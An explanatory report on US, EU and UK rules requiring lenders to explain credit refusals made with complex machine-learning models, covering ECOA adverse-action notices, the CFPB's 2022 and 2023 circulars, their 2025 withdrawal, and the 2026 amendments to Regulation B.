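# Regulators on AI models too complex to explain: the rules, their enforcement and their effect on developers

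## What does it mean to say that a model is too complex to explain?

Lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and they refuse credit when the estimated risk is too high. Suppose a bank turns a woman down for a car loan and she asks why. The bank's staff can see that her score missed the cut-off. But if the score came from a modern machine-learning model, they may have no way of telling which parts of her credit record were responsible.

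A firm that owes an explanation sometimes answers that its model is too complex to explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, rejected that defence in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular it has since withdrawn. Authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom have faced the same answer. The answer is vague because firms can mean at least three different things by it. Firms also owe several different kinds of explanation, so a firm can meet one duty and fail another.

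### How a credit model produces a refusal

A credit model starts from the records of past borrowers, which show how much of their available credit they were using (their utilisation), whether they had missed payments, how long they had held credit, and whether they later defaulted. A fitting procedure searches for the combination of the first three that best separates borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. The lender then runs a new applicant's record through the fitted model to estimate her risk of default.

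Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, write the rule for refusing an applicant as f(x) > c, where x is the applicant's record and c is a cut-off chosen by the lender. The model's output, f(x), is its estimate of her log odds of default (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that she defaults to the chance that she does not).

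The traditional form of f is a scorecard. It attaches points to a limited set of criteria, so that, as Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) put it in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, a human can compute the result. In a typical scorecard the lender sorts each item into bands and gives each band a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the band's share among defaulters divided by its share among non-defaulters. If 30% of past defaulters used more than 80% of their credit limit, against 10% of people who repaid, the weight for that band is log 3, or about 1.1. The lender multiplies this by a fitted coefficient, say 0.8, and gets a contribution of about 0.9. With invented figures for the other items, the car-loan applicant's score might look like this:

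| Item | Contribution to log odds of default |
|---|---|
| Starting value for all applicants | −2.2 |
| Uses more than 80% of her credit limit | +0.9 |
| Recent missed payment | +0.7 |
| Long credit history | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.9 |

A total of −0.9 corresponds to a 29% chance of default. If the bank lends only below 20%, it refuses her, and a clerk can see from the table that the main reason is high utilisation, followed by the missed payment. The table is clear but rigid. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that utilisation of 85% has the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent arrears.

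Statistical scoring of this kind goes back to 1941, and scorecards like the one above had become the industry's default by the 1990s, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). They remain the norm in regulated retail lending. The main alternative is the boosted-tree model, which became more accurate on financial data with the software packages XGBoost and LightGBM, presented in papers in 2016 and 2017. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no conditions (such as utilisation above 60%, then a missed payment in the past two years) to sort applicants into final groups, each with a number attached. Boosting builds such trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the numbers. A finished model may have hundreds of trees.

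In such a model the effect of one item can depend on the others. Suppose that high utilisation alone would add 0.2 to the applicant's log odds and a missed payment alone would also add 0.2, but that the two together add 1.6. Her total is then the same as on the scorecard, and she is again refused. It is unclear how much of the 1.6 is due to utilisation, because removing either item lowers her log odds by 1.4, and those two effects sum to 2.8. A model with hundreds of trees and dozens of items has many such overlaps, and it has no table of points showing what each item adds.

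A neural network raises the same difficulty in another form. It passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear function after each, so every input can affect the output by many routes. Lenders accept this for the sake of accuracy. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, a logistic regression (the method behind most scorecards) ranked the defaulter as riskier 73% of the time, while a neural network did so 79% of the time.

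### What a firm may mean by "too complex"

A lender that calls its model too complex to explain may be making any of these claims:

- It does not understand the model.
- It understands the model but cannot put the matter simply.
- It will not say how the model works, because that is a trade secret.

The usual term for these models, "black box", is ambiguous. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses it both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps proprietary. The term is more useful if it refers only to models whose users, and sometimes makers, cannot follow how they get from inputs to output, with secrecy treated as one possible cause.

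Lack of understanding has two common sources, and one is the model itself. Several US agencies wrote in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that the workings of many automated systems are unclear to most people and, in some cases, even to the developer. A bank that built a boosted-tree model, for example, holds every tree and can rerun any calculation, but it may lack an account of which items mattered that would let its staff predict how the score would move if the record changed.

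The other source is purchasing. The company that uses a model to make decisions (the deployer) usually owes the explanation, but often a different company (the developer) built the model. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms said that they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite the survey in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, and add that vendors may be reluctant to describe how their models work or how they trained them. So much of the ignorance that firms report may not come from complexity, since someone at the vendor may understand the model well enough. Large language models combine both problems, because few financial firms can afford to build one and a model with billions of parameters is hard even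 for its developer to explain.

A firm may also understand its model and still be unable to explain a decision both briefly and accurately. People can follow only about seven rules at once, according to research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, and a full account of a boosted-tree score would run to thousands. The firm has to choose what to include, and that choice can change the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov show this with a simulated applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of her revolving credit. Her largest disadvantage is the delinquency when she is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but it is her credit use when she is compared with narrow passers whose payment histories are more like hers. Her record and the model are the same in both comparisons, so even a firm that understands both can't identify "the main reason" until someone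 chooses a comparison group.

A model can be secret without being complex. A vendor could refuse to publish even a one-page scorecard. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts equally well. She observes that nobody has an obvious way to make money from the simpler model.

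The claims call for different responses. If a firm does not understand its model, an order to disclose will produce nothing useful, and the firm has to study the model further or replace it. If the difficulty is simplification, a regulator can help by defining what counts as a principal reason and specifying which comparison to use. Secrecy raises a legal question about whose interest prevails, which progress in computer science will not settle. In practice the claims also overlap, as when a bank does not understand a model because the vendor keeps its workings secret.

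### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

A firm that wants to be able to give reasons can start with an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or constrained enough that its structure shows how each input affects the output. Scorecards and small decision trees are examples. Rudin argues that no single definition of interpretability can cover every case, because the constraints that make a model understandable vary with the field. Size matters as well as type, since a decision tree with four splits is easy to follow but one with four thousand is not.

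The alternative is to keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards by approximating the model. Some methods, such as those based on Shapley values, divide a score among the inputs. Others search for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. A bank could then tell an applicant that it would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower.

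A post-hoc explanation is faithful if it names what drove the model's output. An explanation can match a model's predictions closely without being faithful. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce many of its predictions with a rule that black defendants will be arrested again. That rule would be a false explanation of a defendant's score, because the original model never used his race. The same thing can happen in lending when items in a credit record are correlated.

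Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong at least some of the time, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it, and the firm could use the explanation instead. This argument is sound for an explanation meant to represent the whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of why one applicant was rejected, which can omit nearly everything about the model and still correctly name the factors that led to the rejection.

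Terms in this field are not settled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how well a human can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how well a human can account for its output. They note that NIST, the US standards institute, uses the two words in nearly the opposite way.

### Three duties to explain

Others besides the refused applicant may want an explanation, and a bank examiner needs a different one than she does. Three duties are easy to confuse.

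The most specific duty is to give a person the reasons for one decision. In the United States, this duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. A lender that takes "adverse action", for example by refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms, must send the applicant a notice of the reasons or tell her that she can ask for one. In this adverse action notice, the lender must specifically and accurately state the principal reasons, meaning the factors that contributed most to the decision. Lenders that use machine learning have the same duty. One step open to them, according to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) from the US research group FinRegLab, is to check that an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they apply it.

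A firm may also have to describe in general terms what data its system uses and by what logic. A bank could meet this duty by telling every applicant that it considers utilisation, missed payments and length of credit history. The car-loan applicant would then know what the bank looks at, but not which of these factors led it to reject her. EU law falls somewhere between the two duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, meaning one that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the leading case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she must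 be able to understand which of her data went into the assessment and how, and that giving her the algorithm would not be enough.

The remaining duty is to a supervisor. A bank may have to satisfy its supervisor that it understands and controls its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out what the US banking agencies regard as good practice. This includes validation, which tests whether a model performs as expected, and "effective challenge", which is criticism by experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. A bank that buys a model should still come to understand its design, data and performance, even if the vendor withholds the code. The guidance does not cover generative AI. It is not itself enforceable, though the agencies can act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

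A bank could do all of that without giving any applicant a reason. This gap drew complaints in November 2026, after the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the banking agencies, published a framework for examining banks' use of AI, or "super intelligence" as the US government now calls it. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers. Better Markets, an advocacy group, objected that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework creates no enforceable standards, and according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it leaves banks' underlying legal obligations as they were. Applicants still have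 a right to reasons under ECOA.

The duties also differ in how much of a secret formula they reveal. Telling an applicant that her credit utilisation and a missed payment counted most reveals very little. A general description of the model reveals more, and a supervisor or a bank's own validators may need to see nearly everything.

### The authorities involved

In the United States:

- The CFPB writes rules under federal consumer finance law, including Regulation B, and supervises and takes action against firms that come under it.
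- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair competition in most sectors of the economy.
- The banking agencies, which are the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, supervise banks.

In the European Union:

- National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, each in its own member state.
- The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, rules on what EU law means when national courts refer questions to it.

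In the United Kingdom:

- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

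## What must a US lender tell a refused applicant, and what did the CFPB say about complex models?

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (15 U.S.C. § 1691), a US bank that refuses a car loan must tell the applicant within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If the refusal letter doesn't give reasons, she has 60 days to ask for them, and the bank then has 30 days to answer. Either way, the bank's statement must contain the "specific reasons" for the refusal.

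A bank also takes adverse action if it declines to lend roughly the amount the applicant requested. But if she accepts its offer of a smaller loan, it owes her no notice under ECOA, according to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. Businesses also have a right to reasons, but those with revenue above $1 million must request them in writing.

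### What counts as a reason

Regulation B makes the statute's phrase more precise. The rule, which appears with its official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. So a bank with a black-box model cannot just tell an applicant that her score missed the cut-off, even when that is the only thing its staff know for certain.

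The commentary fills in the detail:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number, but a list of more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The example in the commentary is "age of automobile".
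- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

Regulation B comes with sample letters, and a lender that uses them properly satisfies the duty. The first form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "unable to verify income", and a blank line for anything else. The main factors against the car-loan applicant on the scorecard were high utilisation and a recent missed payment. The missed payment fits a box on the form ("delinquent past or present credit obligations with others"), but no box covers utilisation. The nearest is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be false because the scorecard did not include her income. Under the appendix, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest box, so the bank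 has to write in the factor it used.

Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, which benefits them more when the model is complex. In a boosted-tree model, an old car might hurt one applicant and make no difference to another. The bank can lawfully give "age of automobile" as the reason and leave the applicant to guess what to do about it.

### Why Congress required reasons

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give refused applicants reasons. According to the accompanying Senate report, lenders who knew they had to explain themselves would be less inclined to discriminate. Applicants would also learn where their credit was weak, and those refused because of wrong information would have a chance to correct it.

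The leading case on these purposes is the Fifth Circuit's *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). Terry Fischl asked GMAC, a car-finance company, to lend him $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. GMAC's credit supervisor thought that his credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would need. The letter Fischl received told him only that "credit references are insufficient". GMAC had also relied on a credit report with two mistakes in it. The report listed one of his two current jobs as past employment, and recorded a store account in good standing as a mere enquiry. GMAC's letter gave him no lead to either mistake, because GMAC had marked the section on outside sources "inapplicable". (Fischl found the credit bureau by himself, and soon got a cheaper loan from a bank.)

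The trial court had accepted GMAC's wording because it closely resembled an entry on the official checklist, but the appeals court reversed that decision. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things, and the judges found it misleading or at best too vague to let Fischl improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. GMAC's staff had assessed the application without a scoring model and knew why they had refused it.

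In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile Inc* (2004), a car dealer looked at Tonja Treadway's credit report, decided that no lender would take her, and did not send her application to one or tell her. The Seventh Circuit held that this was adverse action and that the dealer owed her a notice. The court reasoned that requiring notice helps prevent discrimination. Without it, a dealer could throw away the file of every minority applicant, and the applicants would assume that lenders had rejected them. Although they could in theory sue for discrimination, they would have no reason to suspect it.

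The detail a reason needs depends on which of these purposes it serves. Having to work out and write down why it refused someone may deter a lender from using a discriminatory rule, even if the applicant can't understand the letter. To correct a mistake, the applicant needs to know which entry in her file to check. To improve her credit, she also needs to know which way to change it, and here the commentary falls somewhat short of what the Senate intended. The Senate report gave the example "short residence in the area", but a lender today may write just "length of residence". An inaccurate reason serves none of these purposes, because it hides the real factor and leads the applicant to fix something else.

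### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

A refused borrower often receives a second list, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). This law applies to anyone who acts against a person on the basis of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. Section 1681m of Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires them to name the credit bureau and tell the person that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute it. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. Section 1681g defines these as all the elements that hurt the person's score, in order of importance. The list is limited to four, plus the number of recent credit enquiries if that was also a key factor.

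The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the reasons for the lender's decision, which ECOA requires the lender to give. For example, a bureau may give an applicant a middling score because her credit history is short, and the bank may then refuse her because the loan is too large for her income. "Short credit history" would be a correct key factor but the wrong reason for the refusal. Under the commentary to Regulation B, disclosing the key factors therefore does not satisfy ECOA, and the sample form has separate spaces for the two lists. A bank that cannot explain its own model cannot rely on the bureau's list instead, unless it based its decision on the bureau's score alone.

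### The CFPB's position in 2020

None of these rules mentions machine learning, and the CFPB's early comments on how they applied to it were encouraging. The agency published a blog post on the subject, *Innovation spotlight*, on 7 July 2020, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence* (2020). The CFPB said that 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19 million had too thin a record for a widely used scoring model. It thought AI might let lenders assess some of them, but that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing its adoption. It wanted to reassure lenders that the framework had "built-in flexibility".

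It gave two examples. Lenders need not say how or why a factor mattered, and they need not keep to any particular list of reasons. It also invited firms to try out new kinds of notice under programmes that offered some legal protection, and named three matters it wanted to explore:

- how to determine the principal reasons, given that the methods in the commentary dated from 1982
- how accurate explanation methods are, especially for deep learning and other complex models
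- how to describe unusual data, and the way factors combine, so that consumers understand

AFSA (2020), a lenders' trade group, told its members that the rules allowed flexibility even where an AI process was inherently hard to explain. That was a generous reading of the CFPB's post, which said the flexibility might help where the "key reasons are known" but their link to creditworthiness is not intuitive. For example, a lender might know that the age of the car counted but not why old cars predict default. The post offered no flexibility to a lender that did not know which factors had counted.

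### The argument of the 2022 circular

By May 2022, under its director Rohit Chopra, the CFPB had become much less accommodating. In the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it asked whether lenders still owe specific reasons when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. Its answer was yes, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A lender must give specific reasons for adverse action.
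2. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
3. This duty is the same for all credit decisions, whatever technology the lender uses.
4. Some complex algorithms make it difficult or impossible to identify the reasons accurately.
5. Therefore a lender may not use a complex algorithm when that means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons.

The CFPB also concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an analysis of the circular by the policy firm FedFin, noted that lenders remain responsible when a third party supplies the model.

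The CFPB's early steps are hard to fault legally. ECOA has no exception for complex technology. In a 1983 interpretation, the Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB existed, had already applied the rules on giving reasons for a refusal equally to credit scoring and human judgment.

The CFPB offered no evidence for its factual claim that some algorithms cannot be explained, and it named no type of model. In its press release, it said more tentatively that compliant notices "may not be possible" with some models. Under the circular, whether a lender was breaking the law depended on whether it could find accurate reasons for its own model's decisions. The circular did not ban neural networks or boosted trees.

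The commentary appears to largely prevent a lender from avoiding the need to explain an opaque model by using it only to approve people and sending everyone else to a loan officer. If an applicant's score puts her in a grey area and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. The lender could leave the model out of the notice only if her score had passed and the officer refused her on other grounds.

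The circular's first footnote addresses post-hoc explanations, which many lenders with complex models would say allow them to give reasons. The CFPB wrote that these methods only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

Suppose the bank's explanation software lists utilisation first and the missed payment second. The list would look just as plausible if the software had analysed the model incorrectly, so the bank needs a separate check of its accuracy. It could, for instance, lower the utilisation figure in the applicant's record, run the model again and see how much the score changes. But this kind of check can be inconclusive. In the earlier boosted-tree example, removing either high utilisation or the missed payment lowered the score by the same amount, so the bank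 would learn that both factors mattered but not which to list first.

The footnote did not prohibit post-hoc explanations, but it set no test or acceptable error rate and listed no approved methods. An examiner could have passed most models by accepting a few checks like the one just described, or failed nearly all of them by requiring proof that every notice was right.

The CFPB also added a warning to the top of its 2020 post, calling the post an "incomplete description" of the requirements and directing readers to the circular. The post's description of the rules was accurate but omitted what happens when a lender does not know its reasons for refusing an applicant.

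### The 2023 circular on vague reasons

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with a different failing, in which the lender knows the reason for a refusal but the notice obscures it. The CFPB said that lenders that use AI may not rely on the sample checklist when its entries do not match their real reasons, or use broad or vague wording that conceals the specific reason.

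One of the CFPB's examples is a model that refuses people because of their profession. A notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believed that profession mattered only as a guide to future earnings. The notice has to name the profession because that is what the lender scored.

In the CFPB's other example, a card company cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops or what she buys. The CFPB said that giving "purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" as the reason would probably not be enough. The company would probably have to give details such as the type of establishment, its location or the type of goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the FTC alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

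The CFPB insisted on detail because some models use data from outside the application and the credit file. An applicant expects a lender to look at her missed payments but may not know that it looks at her shopping. The lender need not tell her why a factor mattered, so she learns only what the factor was. The CFPB added that disclosing a factor does not make it lawful to use, because some uses of shopping data could be discriminatory. Chopra summarized the position as "There is no special exemption for artificial intelligence," according to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*.

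### Objections and replies

Much of the industry's complaint was about procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal and invite comments. The American Bankers Association (2024) argued in a letter to several agencies that guidance which changes existing law is in effect a binding rule and needs the same process. In a letter to Chopra about the 2023 circular, the association offered the comments that the industry would have made if the CFPB had asked for them. The law firm Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) also objected that the circular reflected "no public process or input".

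The CFPB's answer was in the circular itself, which it described as a general statement of policy that imposes no legal requirements on outside parties. Most of what the CFPB wrote also came from Regulation B and its commentary, which did go through notice and comment, as the National Consumer Law Center points out (NCLC, 2025). This argument is strong for the sample checklist, because the warning against ticking the closest box was in the appendix long before the circular. It was still there in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy.

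It works less well for the 2022 conclusion. Regulation B does not explicitly forbid a lender to use a model. The CFPB inferred the prohibition from the duty to give reasons. The inference seems sound, but a lender could fairly object that no rule had stated the prohibition. The agency later accepted the procedural complaint. When it withdrew the circulars in May 2025, the CFPB (2025) criticized its past guidance for putting burdens on firms outside the comment process.

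Critics disagreed about how much the 2022 circular changed. FedFin called it a "landmark ruling", while Consumer Finance Monitor (2022), a legal blog, found no new information in it about the requirements. The blog was closer to correct about the content of the duty.

A different complaint was that the CFPB expected lenders to give more detail than its own forms contain. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, another legal blog, compared the spending example with checklist entries such as "unable to verify income" and found an enormous gap in detail. It argued that lenders using alternative data would have to be more specific than those using ordinary credit reports. It also said the 2023 circular had little to do with AI, since the same problem arises with any unusual data.

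This is partly right. "Delinquent credit obligations" covers anything from one late payment to years of default, and the CFPB accepted it. But it does name what counted against the applicant, whereas "purchasing history" names only the kind of data that contained the factor. The phrase "credit references are insufficient", which a court had rejected forty years earlier in Fischl's case, was vague in much the same way. One of the CFPB's own sample letters, for lenders that use credit scoring, also lists "type of occupation" as a reason, so lenders already had wording for the profession example. The CFPB's position was weaker if it meant that a lender must always state a shop's location or the goods bought. Those details belong in a notice only if the model used them, and the CFPB's phrase "as appropriate" left it unclear whether they were always required.

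The complaint that the CFPB has not told lenders how to identify the reasons for a complex model's decisions still has no good answer. Consumer Finance Monitor wrote that the 2022 circular lacked any guidance to help lenders comply, and recalled that the CFPB had acknowledged the difficulty two years earlier. American Banker saw the 2023 circular as an attempt to fill that gap. But that circular only helps a lender word reasons it already knows, such as a penalty for pawn-shop purchases. It doesn't help a lender find out what its model penalised.

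Regulation B prescribes a result and lets lenders choose the method, so the rule does not go out of date with each new technique. But in 2020 the CFPB had named the use of the 1982 methods on AI models, and the accuracy of newer methods, as open questions, and its circulars answered neither. By the end of 2023, a lender with a boosted-tree model knew that an inaccurate notice was unlawful but still did not know how accurate its explanation software had to be.

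## Does the US rule still hold now that the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance?

US lenders must still give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, whatever kind of model they use. The CFPB withdrew both of its circulars on the subject on 12 May 2025, but the duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and the provisions that create it have not changed. The withdrawal has mostly affected how likely a lender is to be penalized for giving the wrong reasons.

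### The withdrawal of May 2025

The CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once, in a single notice (90 Fed. Reg. 20,084). The oldest was a 2011 bulletin on land sales, and the newest were policies only four months old. Russell Vought, the acting director, gave three grounds in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025):

- The CFPB now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and made compliance cheaper. It chose to withdraw everything on the list while it checked each document, because leaving them in place might burden firms unlawfully in the meantime.
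- The CFPB was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, so it had less need of guidance. Other federal agencies and the states could enforce much of the same law.
- Firms had no strong claim to rely on the documents, because guidance generally does not bind anyone and the CFPB would give low priority to pursuing firms that departed from it.

Vought added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

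These grounds would apply to guidance on any subject, and none of them is relevant to whether a lender may use a model it cannot explain. Vought also wrote that the CFPB's guidance had often misread the statutes, but his two examples concerned fees for account information and advances on wages, and he mentioned the circulars only in a list.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argued in an article for consumer lawyers that the withdrawal left the statutes, regulations and official commentary unchanged, and that the CFPB cannot easily withdraw rules that went through notice and comment. NCLC described the withdrawal as a pause for review and said a later director could reverse it as easily as Vought had ordered it.

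NCLC is right about the duty to give reasons. The CFPB's guidance went beyond the existing text only in its 2022 inference that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. A lender could now argue that Regulation B governs only the notice, not the choice of model. This argument would gain it very little, because it would still break the rule every time it refused an applicant and sent an inaccurate notice.

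### What the circulars did in practice

The CFPB's circulars impose no obligations on lenders, but their standard wording has the director instruct staff to act as the circular describes. The CFPB explained in the 2023 circular that it also meant circulars to show partners, such as state attorneys general, what approach it would take in joint enforcement. So from 2022, CFPB examiners had written instructions not to accept the excuse that a model was too complex to explain. Examiners can still cite Regulation B, but under the withdrawal notice the CFPB should not rely on the circulars while it reviews them.

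The withdrawal matters less in court, because judges were already free to disagree with a circular. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, though it said they may still look to agencies for help. With this in mind, the CFPB under Chopra published a compendium of its recent guidance in January 2025 and said it hoped that courts would find the reasoning useful. A judge can find an argument persuasive even if the agency no longer stands by it. NCLC notes, for example, that courts occasionally cite an FTC staff commentary on credit reporting that the FTC withdrew in 2011.

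The law firm Venable observed in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that guidance had shaped business practices and how firms modelled risk, even when the CFPB was not acting on it. Christine Hines of the National Association of Consumer Advocates thought that banks might miss some of the certainty it gave them, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB to Withdraw 67 Guidance Documents in Trump Pullback*. The 67 documents included the CFPB's policies on no-action letters and "sandbox" approvals, through which a firm could ask for some legal protection while it tried something new. Lenders therefore had fewer ways to find out whether the CFPB would accept their explanation software.

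The cut in enforcement probably matters more than the loss of the documents. Applicants can sue under ECOA, as Terry Fischl did, and anyone who reads the letter can see that a reason such as "credit references are insufficient" is vague. But they cannot tell from the letter whether a reason is inaccurate. If the bank tells the car-loan applicant that high utilisation was the main factor against her, when its model gave more weight to something else, the letter will look proper and she is unlikely to sue. Someone has to test the model to find the error, and outside a lawsuit only the lender and its supervisors can do that.

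Private suits help even less with the separate notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. NCLC (2026) told members of a congressional committee in August that many courts have held that consumers cannot sue when this notice requirement is violated. In those courts, only public authorities can enforce it. NCLC also asked Congress to extend the right to reasons to people who are turned down by a landlord or whose bank account is closed or frozen, since ECOA covers only credit.

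### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB later amended Regulation B itself, this time through notice and comment. It proposed the changes in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, and adopted the rule as proposed on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) made one main change, removing liability for disparate impact, which arises when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

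Suppose a model counts an old car against applicants, and members of one ethnic group tend to drive older cars and so are refused more often. Under the old commentary, the lender could be liable even if it did not intend this. It could defend itself by showing that the practice met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Under the new commentary, a neutral factor is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

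The CFPB argued that ECOA's text lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination statutes, and that the Federal Reserve had based the old provision solely on legislative history. But that history includes a 1976 Senate report that told courts and agencies they were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices and named the employment cases they should follow. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replied that Congress had written the statute with those cases in mind and that regulators of both parties had read it the same way for fifty years. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows claims based on effects, and after *Loper Bright*, a court that hears one will have to decide that for itself.

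The rule does not change the duty to give reasons. The amending text revises four sections of the regulation (1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15) and parts of the commentary, but not section 1002.9, which contains the duty, or the commentary on that section. Under one revised passage, a lender that rejects someone because she does not qualify for a special credit programme must still notify her as section 1002.9 requires. The summary of the regulation in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists notice of adverse action among its subjects.

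Even so, the change makes notices less useful for helping applicants and courts detect discrimination, which was one of their original purposes. If a notice gives "age of automobile" as the reason, an applicant who could once have argued that this factor shut out people like her must now show that the lender meant it to. That will often be difficult with a machine-learning model, because a fitting procedure set the weight on each factor and the lender may not have intended to exclude anyone.

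The change also removes a reason for lenders to study their models. A lender that might have to defend its refusal rates had to know which factors produced them and whether a fairer model would predict just as well. The CFPB accepted part of this when it wrote that lenders may put less effort into reviewing neutral policies that exclude some rural borrowers. It expected other laws to limit the effect. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, but it does not cover the typical car loan or credit card.

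Some federal agencies seem more concerned about proxies than others. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

On 1 May 2026 the CFPB also cut back a separate part of Regulation B, which requires lenders to report data on small-business loans to the government. The items it dropped include the reasons for refusals. A small business can still get reasons from its lender, but regulators and researchers will not have this data to compare reasons across lenders.

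Two lawsuits seek to overturn the April rule. Two non-profit fair-housing groups and two consultancies filed the first on 27 May 2026 in the federal court in Washington, DC. They claim that the CFPB exceeded its powers and failed to follow required procedures, and they challenge the appointment of its acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

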